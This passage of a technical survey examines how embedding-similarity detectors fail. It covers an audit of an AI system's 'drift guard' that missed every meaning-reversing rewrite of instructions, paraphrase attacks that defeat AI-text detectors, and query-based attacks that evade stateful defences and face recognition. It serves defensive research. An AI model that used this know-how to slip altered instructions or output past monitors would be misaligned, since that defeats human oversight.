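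The best recent source on larger commercial encoders is *SAGE*, in which Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Cohere, Voyage and Google on academic papers, laws and news articles. They made three kinds of surface change to each document, such as typos and synonyms, and three that altered its meaning. They then checked whether each model rated the surface change as most similar to the original, a summary next and the altered meaning last, which they considered the right order. Google's gemini-embedding-001 produced this order for 31.9% of the documents and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small for 1.1%.

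The second model's score doesn't support Goel and colleagues' claims that it is extremely brittle and that such models fail on noisy text. Negating a few statements in a long article leaves nearly all of its words in place, whereas a summary drops most of them. An encoder that hardly responds to any small edit, harmless or not, will therefore rank the summary last and fail the test, yet it might be the hardest of the five to evade with typos. The low scores do show that these encoders rank documents by something other than agreement in meaning.

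### Reversed meaning, unchanged similarity

The clearest evidence comes from Frias's audit of a "drift guard" in a working AI system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tried 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the guard caught none of them. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a rule about patients with chest pain gave a similarity of 0.9608.

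A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped. Fifteen faithful rewrites had cosines between 0.869 and 0.993, almost the same range as the harmful edits. Even a threshold tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on harmful and faithful edits) of less than 0.58, when guessing gives 0.50. The guard did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", rather than on negation.

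Across nine encoder configurations and 20 originals, a full restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as a reversal in all 180 comparisons. This is mostly because of how people write. They reverse an instruction by inserting or swapping a word, but tend to replace nearly every word when they restate it faithfully. In these texts, about 72% of the combined vocabulary of the original and a natural reversal appeared in both, compared with about 6% for a full restatement.

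Encoders seem to represent negation at least partly. When Frias compared reversals and restatements that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders scored a paraphrase as more similar to the original than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Each condition had only ten pairs, all labelled by one person and written in the style of one project, so the exact rates may not carry over to other texts.

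Other studies also find that embeddings encode negation but that it has little effect on similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoder of a model that matches captions with images. Adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If the length stays the same, the cosine is 0.95, which is above all the usual thresholds. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence. The new sentence has a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating one of the two raises it to 0.98. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that, across a range of encoders, negated sentences caused errors in 29% of cases, compared with 9% when a word was replaced by a more general one.

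A detector that looks for copies may be right to match a text whose meaning has been reversed. A fact-checker wants the negated version of a false claim to lead to the same article, and *When Claims Evolve* counts it as a weakness that Sentence-T5, trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another, loses the match after a negation. But an evader, who wants to keep the meaning and lose the match, also benefits, because the edit that moves the embedding furthest is a faithful rewrite in new words. Lowering the threshold to catch such rewrites also makes the detector match more texts with reversed meanings.

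### Limiting an attacker by cosine similarity

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, used cosine similarity to check whether a changed message kept its meaning. They trained a spam filter against a simulated spammer who changes the embeddings of his messages. Without a restriction, he does best by turning them into nonsense. In one example, a string of random letters got past the filter more easily than a sensible rewording, but its cosine with the original was only 0.735, compared with 0.992 for the rewording. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.9 rules out the nonsense but would not rule out most of the reversals in Frias's audit, so the limit preserves wording more than meaning.

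The paper states that this restriction makes the set of permitted vectors non-convex, for any limit δ between −1 and 1. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set, which makes searching much easier. The claim holds for negative limits, and the paper's illustration uses one. For a positive limit it's wrong. If x and y both have a cosine of at least δ with a reference r of length one, then

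(x + y)·r ≥ δ(|x| + |y|) ≥ δ|x + y|

so their sum, and every point on the line between them, is permitted as well. The experiments used limits of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, all of which give an ordinary convex cone.

The evader's problem is still non-convex, because the embedding has to end up outside a cone around the reference. At a threshold of 0.80, embeddings 37° to the left and right of the reference both evade detection, but the point halfway between them lies in the same direction as the reference. Scaling embeddings to length one causes a second difficulty, because the line between two points on a sphere passes through its interior, where vectors are shorter than one. With real text, there is also nothing halfway between two sentences. Benfield and colleagues move the vectors directly and don't check whether any message has the spammer's final vector.

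A search that only accepts improvements can get stuck. Two word changes might cross the threshold together even though each one alone raises the similarity, and such a search would never try the pair. The reported number of edits may therefore be well above the minimum.

### Paraphrase, and retrieval as a defence

Early detectors of AI-generated text relied on statistical traces of machine writing, which paraphrasing removes. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion weights and settings for how many words it changes and how far it reorders the content. On one task, the detector DetectGPT recognised 70.3% of the texts written by the language model GPT-2 XL, but only 4.6% after DIPPER paraphrased them at its strongest setting.

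The proposed defence compares a suspect text with everything the provider's model has written. Krishna's team tried two methods. P-SP is an encoder that averages, much like the idealised one above. BM25 is an older search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The table shows the share of paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers each method detected at a threshold that flags 1% of human-written texts. DIPPER changed roughly 60% of the words.

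| Texts on file | P-SP | P-SP, reordered too | BM25 | BM25, reordered too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 by GPT-2 XL | 95.6% | 87.7% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| 9,000 by three models, same questions | 88.9% | 75.4% | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| 46,000, mostly chatbot replies | 94.0% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Averages and word counts don't depend on word order, so reordering alone can't lower these scores. DIPPER probably changes more of the wording when it also has to rearrange the content. Simple word matching beat the embedding in every row, even with 60% of the words changed. Paraphrases tend to keep names and technical terms, which BM25 weights most heavily.

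Detection held up fairly well as the database grew from one million to 15 million texts, with the detection rate falling from 98.3% to 97.3% for continuations of books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style text. Short passages were a bigger problem. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when passages were only 20 words long, and it needed about 50 words to work well.

These rates are weak evidence about an attacker's minimum budget. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text once and didn't select the versions that evaded the detector, so the attack wasn't adaptive. Their main check on meaning used P-SP, which one of the two detectors under test also uses. A paraphrase passed if its P-SP similarity to the original exceeded 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same passage, while unrelated passages from one book averaged 0.09. Any paraphrase that passed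 was therefore within about 40° of the original for that detector. The team also collected human ratings, which don't depend on P-SP. The defence covers only models whose provider keeps a record of their output, and anyone can run an openly available model without leaving such a record.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a result in which the accuracy of retrieval-based detection fell by 75% after five successive rounds of paraphrasing. The survey notes that it's unclear whether the detector failed on texts that kept their meaning or the paraphrasing had destroyed the meaning. Krishna's team had predicted a loss of meaning, warning that repeated paraphrasing makes a text drift too far from its source. Without an independent check on meaning, the result doesn't show how much rewriting is needed to evade the detector while preserving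 what the text says.

### Rephrased benchmark questions

For contamination checks, a better test of whether a rewrite keeps what matters is to train a model on the rewritten questions and see if it does better on the original ones. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did this with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The rewritten questions clearly still gave away the answers. Training on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, raised the model's score from 54.8 to 85.9. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 28.7 to 95.3.

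The team then tested detection on 200 pairs for each of three subjects. Half the pairs were a question and its rewrite, and the other half were random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed rewrites and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. Both encoders used a threshold of 0.5.

| Check | Reworded in English: algebra, sociology, US history | Translated into Chinese: algebra, sociology, US history |
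| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten words in a row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| English encoder | 0.985, 0.985, 0.805 | 0.179, 0.020, 0 |
| Multilingual encoder | 0.934, 0.985, 0.111 | 0.939, 1, 0.985 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 0.960, 0.940, 0.970 | 0.990, 0.950, 0.980 |

The zeros in the first row mean less than they appear to, because the rewriting procedure kept only versions that this kind of overlap check had missed. The versions were not selected to evade the encoders, so the encoders' scores show how well they handle ordinary rewording, which for English is mostly well. The English encoder fails almost completely on translated text, where its score of 0.020 corresponds to finding about one of the 100 genuine pairs.

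The multilingual encoder's F1 of 0.111 on the English rewordings of the US history questions is hard to believe, given that it scores 0.985 on the Chinese versions. False alarms can't explain the low score, since an encoder that found all the rewordings would still have an F1 of 0.67 if it flagged every random pair. Either the encoder missed nearly all the rewordings or the figure is a mistake.

No single threshold suited every subject. In the team's plots, a threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra, where the questions resemble each other, but misses rewrites in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 produces many false alarms in algebra. The team proposes using the embedding only to pick the most similar candidates, then having GPT-4 judge each pair. This method also worked for programming problems. When the rewrite was in another programming language, its F1 scores were 0.974 or more, compared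 with 0.44 to 0.79 for the two encoders.

Later work has kept this division of labour. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, for example, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. For the reasoning benchmark MuSR, the highest similarity it found was about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates. The search takes a lot of computation, and embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

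*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) returns to matching short strings of words but lets similar words count as matches. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only this softer search flagged, with a manual verdict on each. Several verdicts confirm that the training text revealed the content in different words. A soft match over ten words can still catch a rewrite that evades an exact match of the same length, and it doesn't require a similarity threshold for the whole text.

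## Attackers who see only the answers, and detectors that watch their queries

Most of the perturbation budgets for images so far are for an attacker who can compute the encoder's gradient. An attacker outside the company that runs the detector usually can't, so he submits an image, sees the answer and tries again. The size of his final change depends on how much he learns from each answer and how many answers he can get.

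### Scores, decisions and substitutes

Researchers call an attack score-based if the system returns its similarity score, and decision-based if it returns only "match" or "no match".

An attacker who sees the similarity scores can measure the gradient by changing the image slightly along one pattern at a time and comparing the new score with the old one. A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels has n = 37,632 values, so measuring the whole gradient takes 37,632 comparisons. A white-box attacker gets it from a single pass through the network. If the score-based attacker tries only m random patterns at right angles to each other, those patterns capture on average a share m/n of the gradient's squared length. A step along this partial gradient therefore lowers the similarity by about √(m/n) times as much as the best step of the same size. With 100 queries, that is about 5%. A step half as good as the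 best one takes n/4, or 9,408, queries, and four times as many for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

After Q queries, the attacker needs a change about √(n/Q) times as large as the white-box change, the same rule that Fawzi and colleagues found for random subspaces. For the face crop, the factor is 6.1 after 1,000 queries and 1.9 after 10,000. This estimate assumes that the detector responds linearly and that the attacker doesn't know which patterns matter. Real attackers often search only coarse patterns, which makes n smaller.

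A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of information, and practically none deep inside the match region, where every small change gets the same answer. Decision-based attackers therefore usually start from a heavily altered image that already evades the detector, then work back towards the original while staying just across the threshold. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes one method that estimates each score the attacker can't see from the answers to 50 slightly different images, which multiplies the number of queries by 50.

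An attacker who uses a substitute model doesn't need to query the target. He has to make a larger change, though, because he can't check whether a small one has worked.

### How the change shrinks with more queries

*Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested decision-based attacks on a version of ArcFace. It used 500 pairs of LFW photographs, each pair showing the same person, and recorded the smallest change that broke the match within a given number of queries. The table gives the average ℓ2 norms of these changes. At this image size, a norm of 1 corresponds to 1.3 grey levels.

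| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-OPT | 17.54 | 11.19 | 4.66 | 2.57 |
| HopSkipJump | 11.4 | 7.62 | 3.8 | 2.32 |
| Evolutionary | 13.73 | 7.17 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| Evolutionary, face area only | 7.99 | 4.20 | 1.81 | 1.20 |
| The same, reusing earlier successes | 6.39 | 3.58 | 1.71 | 1.19 |

The white-box median for ArcFace was 0.60. The comparison is rough because the networks and thresholds differ, but after 1,000 yes-or-no answers the attacker still seems to need a change 10 to 30 times as large as the white-box one, and after 10,000 answers, one two to four times as large. For the best attack, doubling the queries from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the change by 44%, but doubling them from 5,000 to 10,000 cut it by only 30%. Knowing where the face is helps a lot at first and much less later.

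With the evolutionary attack, impersonation required a larger change than evasion on LFW (1.82 after 10,000 queries) but a smaller change on a collection with more varied poses (0.96, compared with 1.27 for evasion). Byun and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each collection, and a looser threshold for the varied poses would explain the reversal.

### A second detector that watches the first one's users

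Thousands of near-identical images from one user are an odd thing for a service to receive. Chen and colleagues built a detector around this. They placed it in front of an image classifier that returned only labels, and it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each new query into 256 numbers. The team trained it to put shifted, rotated or brightened copies of a picture close together and unrelated pictures far apart.
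2. The program measures the straight-line distance from this embedding to every stored embedding from the same account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, and clears its history.

The team set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it. They chose 50 neighbours because the threshold needed to keep this false positive rate rises steeply as the number of neighbours increases to about 50, then levels off.

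This is also an embedding-similarity detector, with the user's own recent queries as references, and it has the same threshold problem. But here only the attacker's final image has to stay close to the original, so his test queries can be as distorted as he likes. Queries that are far apart, however, give him a less accurate estimate of the slope at the point he cares about.

Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures. The attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 (about 13 grey levels). He loses an account each time he is detected.

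| Attack | Success | Queries | Detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, brightness varied | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient estimation, disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Substitute trained on the answers, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first three rows there is one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the detector must store 50 queries before it can flag another. The number of accounts is therefore little more than the number of queries divided by 51, so an attack that uses fewer queries needs fewer accounts, even if the detector catches it every time.

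Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke the same defence with 2 to 21 accounts in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. One attack that saw only labels needed 146 queries and three accounts. Part of the improvement comes from an easier goal, since several of these attacks accepted any wrong label. But an evader also has this easier goal, because any answer other than "match" will do.

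*Blacklight* (2020) criticises the account-based design for this reason and for clearing the history after every detection. Its system keeps one history for all users and refuses suspicious queries instead of cancelling accounts. It compares hashes of small stretches of the image, which is fast enough for heavy traffic. At first, it reduced the success of six standard attacks to zero.

### Refusals reveal the threshold

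The attacker can also infer from each refusal that his last query was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues showed that attacks can use this information to space their queries just far enough apart. Against four such defences, success rose from nearly zero in most cases to 99% or more for at least one attack on every dataset tested. But on ImageNet, an adapted boundary attack still failed against Blacklight 62% of the time.

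In the cheaper cases, the defence added little to the cost of an attack. On CIFAR-10, gradient estimation from scores took about 900 queries with no defence and about 1,540 against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues put the cost of the extra queries at $1 to $18.

A stricter Blacklight setting, which counted queries as similar at a distance of 0.7 instead of 0.5, still let every attack succeed more than 63% of the time, and it raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary small pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, plotted the trade-off between detections and false alarms for Blacklight and a similar system, PIHA. More detections always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker spread his queries more widely. But spreading them more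 widely also made his gradient estimates worse.

Their general theorem adds little to these measurements. It gives an upper bound on the detection rate, but that bound is noticeably below 100% only when a typical test query is further from the original than two unrelated images are from each other on average. An attacker estimating a gradient uses queries much closer to the original than that.

### What a watcher does to the final change

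Byun and colleagues measured how much larger the attacker's final change becomes, which success rates don't show. They put a detector of Chen's type in front of the face encoder that used a general-purpose measure of visual similarity and a history of 100 queries. The ordinary attacks set off the detector 166 to 192 times per image, out of about 200 possible.

They then added random variation to the queries, and the detector flagged none of them on 100 test images. When the variation was spread over the whole picture, the average change after 10,000 queries was 11.69 (15.4 grey levels), about eight times the 1.44 for the same attack without a detector. When most of the variation was in the background, the average change was 3.47 (4.6 grey levels), about three times the 1.20 without a detector.

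Judging by the earlier table, the attacker who varied the whole picture did about as well as he would have with 1,200 unwatched queries, and the one who varied the background did about as well as with 2,500. Varying the background worked better because the query detector responds to the background and the face encoder mostly ignores it. The detector therefore registered his queries as different, even though the face encoder's outputs for them were nearly the same.

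This is the most useful experiment of its kind, but it probably overstates the attacker's success. Byun and colleagues built the detector from an encoder that wasn't trained for the task. They also report no false positive rate for its threshold, so a stricter one might have been practical. The results with the detector cover only the first 100 of the 500 pairs used without it.

### Three systems that claimed complete robustness

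Some later detectors look at more than one pair of queries at a time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that innocent queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that attackers can tune their queries to stay just outside a pairwise threshold. Its detector, QPA, links similar queries into graphs and uses the shape of each graph to detect attacks. GWAD compares the change from one query to the next with the change before it. AdvQDet keeps the simple comparison but uses a better encoder, trained on attacked images so that altered copies stay close. All three papers claim that Feng's adaptive attacks never succeeded against their detectors.

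Ali, Azad and colleagues tested these claims with an attacker who sees scores, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. GWAD failed against an ordinary attack when they measured the change by its largest value instead of its ℓ2 norm. When each value could change by up to 13 grey levels, over 99% of attacks succeeded, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. QPA's own evaluation had also used mostly ℓ2 attacks. In Ali and colleagues' tests, 1% of those attacks succeeded against QPA, while an attack limited to the same 13 grey levels succeeded 59.5% of the time on its first run.

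AdvQDet was much harder to beat. Ali and colleagues designed a new attack for it that exploits a weakness it shares with Byun's detector. Both compare whole pictures, but the attacker needs to keep only the part he is testing constant. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures on which this attack had succeeded after a given number of runs, each of up to 700 queries.

| Runs so far | Largest change per value | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
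| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 grey levels | 21% | 11% |
| 5 | 13 | 34.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 13 | 39% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 18 | 54% | 35% |
| 22 | 23 | 75.5% | 49% |

The last two rows combine more runs with a larger budget, so they don't show how much each contributed. Repeated runs are realistic wherever a service deletes old queries to save space, because the attacker can wait and start again. Random cropping (keeping only a random part of each query before processing it) removes some of the varied surroundings, and roughly halved the success rate at the smallest budget.

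AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the queries from a more conventional attack, which left about two unflagged per run, yet after ten runs the attack had succeeded on 24.5% of the pictures. About twenty unflagged queries allow very little searching, so for those pictures a coarse random pattern at 13 grey levels must often be enough. A detector that works by recognizing a search can't help in such cases.

The AdvQDet paper did not measure false alarms between different classes. On German traffic signs, Ali and colleagues found that a cosine threshold of 0.90 wrongly flagged 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs and 16.4% of the stop signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowered the rates to 72.6% and 0.5%. Contamination searches also produce false matches on cybersecurity texts, but the consequences are worse here because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored answer to the earlier query it matched, which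 may be a different speed limit.

### Repairing the similarity measure

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) traces part of the problem to a shortcut in how Blacklight compares images. Ideally, a detector would count two images as similar if any part of one closely resembles any part of the other. Checking every pair of parts takes too long, so Blacklight compares hashes of a few samples. An attacker can then look for queries that are close by the ideal measure but far apart by Blacklight's approximation, and the paper describes an efficient way to do this.

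Their repair has two stages. The first rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does and adds secret randomness to the rounding, so that the attacker can't predict which small changes will alter the result. This stage collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. The second stage tests whether the classifier's confidence drifts systematically from one query in a group to the next. An attacker produces such a drift by choosing each query based on earlier answers, whereas similar frames from a security camera shouldn't show one. Because the second stage removes false alarms, the first can use a looser threshold.

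The team hid attack queries among ordinary pictures and camera stills. Averaged over five attacks, the system and Blacklight scored as follows:

| Detector | Attack queries found, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | False positives, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Two-stage system | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

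(The paper defines its false positive rate in two incompatible ways, so the last column is only good for comparing the systems with each other.)

Two of Feng's adaptive attacks never succeeded against the first stage within 50,000 queries. I would not consider the problem solved, because with 20 pictures per collection, a true success rate of about 14% could still produce no successes. A bigger concern is that the same two attacks also never succeeded against plain Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so Lee and colleagues evidently ran them in a weaker form or under harder conditions. They also didn't try the attack that Ali's team used on AdvQDet.

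### Where watching can help

A service can watch only the queries that pass through it, so this kind of detection suits face verification that runs on a company's servers, particularly if opening an account costs money or requires a document. Detection also works better if the service returns decisions without scores. Chen and colleagues found that their detector stopped working once the attacker could see scores, because the attacker could then infer the answer at one point from queries some distance away.

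Almost all of these experiments test defenses for classifiers, and they don't measure an advantage that a platform blocking known pictures has. A decision-based attacker needs answers from both sides of the threshold, so many of the attacker's queries will match the same banned picture. The platform could act on the second or third such match without a separate system to monitor queries. Face verification lacks this advantage because legitimate customers also match the same reference each time they log in.

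Watching queries doesn't help if the encoder runs on the user's phone, as in the scanning proposals that Jain and colleagues studied, or if the attacker works on a substitute model. Either way, the only query the service receives is the finished image. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on attacks computed on other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

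Substitutes also limit the usefulness of watching queries, because an attacker with a good substitute would stop querying. In Byun's experiment, watching queries raised the average change made by the attacker who varied the whole picture to 15.4 grey levels. The changes that Yang and colleagues transferred from other face encoders altered no value by more than 8.

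## Training encoders to move less

An attacker with a good substitute model never has to query the service, but the change they compute must still move the service's embedding far enough to cross the threshold. If the encoder responds less to small changes, every attack needs a larger change, wherever the attacker computed it. Engineers can train for this by attacking the encoder during training, or they can design the network so that its response has a provable limit. With either method, it is hard to reduce the encoder's response to attacks without also reducing its response to every other change in the input.

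### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats two steps. For each training image x, an attack looks for the change δ, within a budget ε, that moves the embedding most. The training program then adjusts the encoder's weights so that this change moves it less. As a single problem:

minimise, over the weights, the average over x of max ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack starts from a slightly altered image, since the gradient is zero at an exact copy. The formula also has a useless solution, an encoder that gives every image the same embedding, so training needs a second term that keeps the embeddings of different items apart.

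In RobFR, Yang and colleagues trained face encoders to sort photographs by person and used the same loss for the attack, which altered the photographs to make the sorting as wrong as possible. The attack took nine steps of one grey level each and could change each pixel value by at most eight levels. As Brau and colleagues point out, such an attack only approximates the worst change, so the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness.

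The table compares encoders trained with and without attacks, presumably with the same architecture. The last two columns give the median size, in grey levels, of the smallest change that broke a match. These changes were found with the same attacks used earlier on the undefended encoders.

| Loss | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Evasion, ℓ2 | Evasion, ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 99.6% → 91.3% | 0.78 → 2.06 | 1.66 → 10.34 |
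| SphereFace | 99.6% → 88.9% | 0.70 → 1.43 | 1.50 → 9.88 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% → 85.0% | 0.74 → 2.00 | 1.41 → 9.88 |
| CosFace | 99.7% → 86.2% | 0.85 → 1.96 | 1.78 → 9.83 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% → 87.7% | 0.81 → 1.86 | 1.72 → 9.89 |

Plain softmax did best in all three columns after adversarial training. TRADES, a variant that directly penalises the difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images, raised the median ℓ2 slightly further, to 2.38, with 91.0% accuracy.

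For ArcFace, the ℓ∞ budget grew by a factor of 5.8, but the ℓ2 budget grew by only 2.3. The training attack could change every pixel value, but only slightly, so the encoder learned to ignore faint noise over the whole face and improved less against stronger changes to a small area, such as patterned glasses. In a rough model where an encoder responds equally to a share p of the pixel values and ignores the rest, its ℓ∞ budget is 1/√p times its ℓ2 budget. Under the repeated-step attack, ArcFace's ratio rose from 2.0 to 4.6, as if that share had fallen from 25% to 5%.

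### What the lost accuracy costs

At 87.7% accuracy, the encoder misjudged about 740 of the 6,000 test pairs, while the ordinary ArcFace network misjudged 18. If the errors are evenly split between misses and false matches, about one unrelated pair in eight now matches, which is too many for a detector with a large database to use that threshold.

Suppose the defender raises the threshold until only 0.3% of unrelated pairs match again. If the similarities of same-person and different-person pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an error rate of 12.3% means their averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart. The new threshold would be 2.75 standard deviations above the different-person average, and therefore above the same-person average too. The encoder would then miss about two-thirds of genuine pairs even without an attack, so the median change needed for evasion would be zero instead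 of 1.86. Real similarity distributions are less regular, but the measured gain clearly depends on accepting far more false matches.

The impersonation figures suggest that the thresholds did change. With ordinary ArcFace training, impersonation took a smaller ℓ2 change than evasion (0.62 versus 0.81). After adversarial training, it took a larger change than evasion (2.35 versus 1.86), as it did for all the other adversarially trained encoders. A narrower cap would have this effect, and would be the natural choice if training had pushed unrelated faces closer together.

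Training helps the defender only if it reduces the encoder's response to an attacker's patterns more than its response to the differences between items. If training halves every angle between embeddings, a given pixel change turns an embedding only half as far, but unrelated pictures are also half as far apart, so the defender has to halve the radius of the cap to keep the same false-match rate. In the estimate for an exact copy, ε ≈ arccos τ / σ₁, both arccos τ and σ₁ halve, so the budget stays the same. Two encoders should therefore be compared at equal false-match rates, but most of the comparisons of robust encoders below do not do this.

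### Compression, rounding and random resizing

RobFR also includes three defences that leave the encoder unchanged and process the picture before it reaches the encoder. One compresses the picture as a JPEG, one rounds the pixel values more coarsely, and one resizes it by a random amount and pads the edges. The table gives the median evasion budgets in grey levels, with an undefended softmax network for comparison.

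| Defence | Accuracy | ℓ2, one step | ℓ2, repeated steps | ℓ2, optimisation | ℓ∞, repeated steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6% | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| JPEG | 99.6% | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Coarser rounding | 99.6% | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 4.56 |

Random resizing matched adversarial ArcFace training in the ℓ2 budget an attack needed, with almost no loss of accuracy, but this result may not hold against adaptive attacks. JPEG compression and coarser rounding both contain a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an adaptive attacker computes gradients through a smooth approximation of it. Against random resizing, an adaptive attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a change that works on most of them. The attacks as Yang and colleagues describe them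 include neither adjustment.

The figures also suggest that the attacks were too weak. Repeated steps need a change only 8% larger than the optimisation attack does on the undefended network, but 81% larger with JPEG compression, so most of JPEG's apparent protection comes from the attack getting stuck. The attack with momentum, which steers by a running average of past gradients, needed a larger change than plain repeated steps on every undefended encoder, but a smaller one with JPEG and, in ℓ∞, with random resizing (4.25 instead of 4.56). This is another sign of weak attacks, because averaging helps when single gradients are unreliable. An attack that averaged over many random draws at each step would probably lower the 1.86 too.

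### Layers that cannot stretch distances

To get a guarantee, engineers can build the encoder from layers that never move two inputs further apart. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value. The ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, has a constant of 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Engineers can then compute the radius from a single pass through the encoder.

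In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built an image encoder this way, with 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers. Each layer subtracts a correction from its input, scaled so that the distance between two inputs can't grow. They first trained the encoder on ImageNet to imitate DreamSim, a similarity measure that joins the embeddings of three large encoders, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO. Then they trained it on human judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third.

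With L = 1, an exact copy can't fall below a threshold of 0.80 unless its change has an ℓ2 norm of at least 0.64, by the path argument given earlier. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels that is 0.42 grey levels. (The paper's own proposition, that the similarity falls by at most the size of the change, gives only 0.20.)

The guarantee requires the unscaled embedding to have a length of at least one, since scaling up a shorter vector would magnify its movements. LipSim therefore adds a constant vector to every embedding to lengthen it, and abstains if the result is still too short, which never happened on the test pictures. A detector would have to treat an abstention as a match, or attackers would try to cause one. If the constant vector is long, it also brings the embeddings closer together, and the defender needs a much higher threshold than 0.80.

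The table shows how often each measure agreed with people about which of two pictures was closer to a reference picture. Guessing would give 50%. The attack changed only the reference picture, by no more than the given ℓ2 norm.

| Encoder | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
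| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% |

LipSim is about ten points less accurate than the others on unaltered pictures, but changes that ruin their accuracy barely affect it. Its provable robustness is much weaker than its results under attack suggest. For the version with 85.6% accuracy, Ghazanfari and colleagues could certify a correct answer in 62.9% of cases for changes with a norm of up to 0.14, 35.4% for 0.28 and 11.2% for 0.42. Training with a larger margin between the two candidates raised the figure for 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered accuracy to 82.9%. At a norm of about one half, the proof covers at most a quarter of the cases, while the attack leaves more than four-fifths intact.

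These results don't measure a detector's performance, because choosing between two pictures needs no threshold and the experiment therefore has no false-match rate. The paper leaves copy detection to future work. In another test, a change of norm 1.0 moved DreamSim's embedding to an average cosine distance of about 0.6 from the original but hardly moved LipSim's. That is impressive only if LipSim's embeddings of unrelated pictures are still far apart.

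### Bounds carried through the network: CertPHash

Limiting every layer restricts what the network can learn. The alternative is to leave the layers free and include in the training a calculation of how far the output can move for a given change in the input. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for perceptual hashing.

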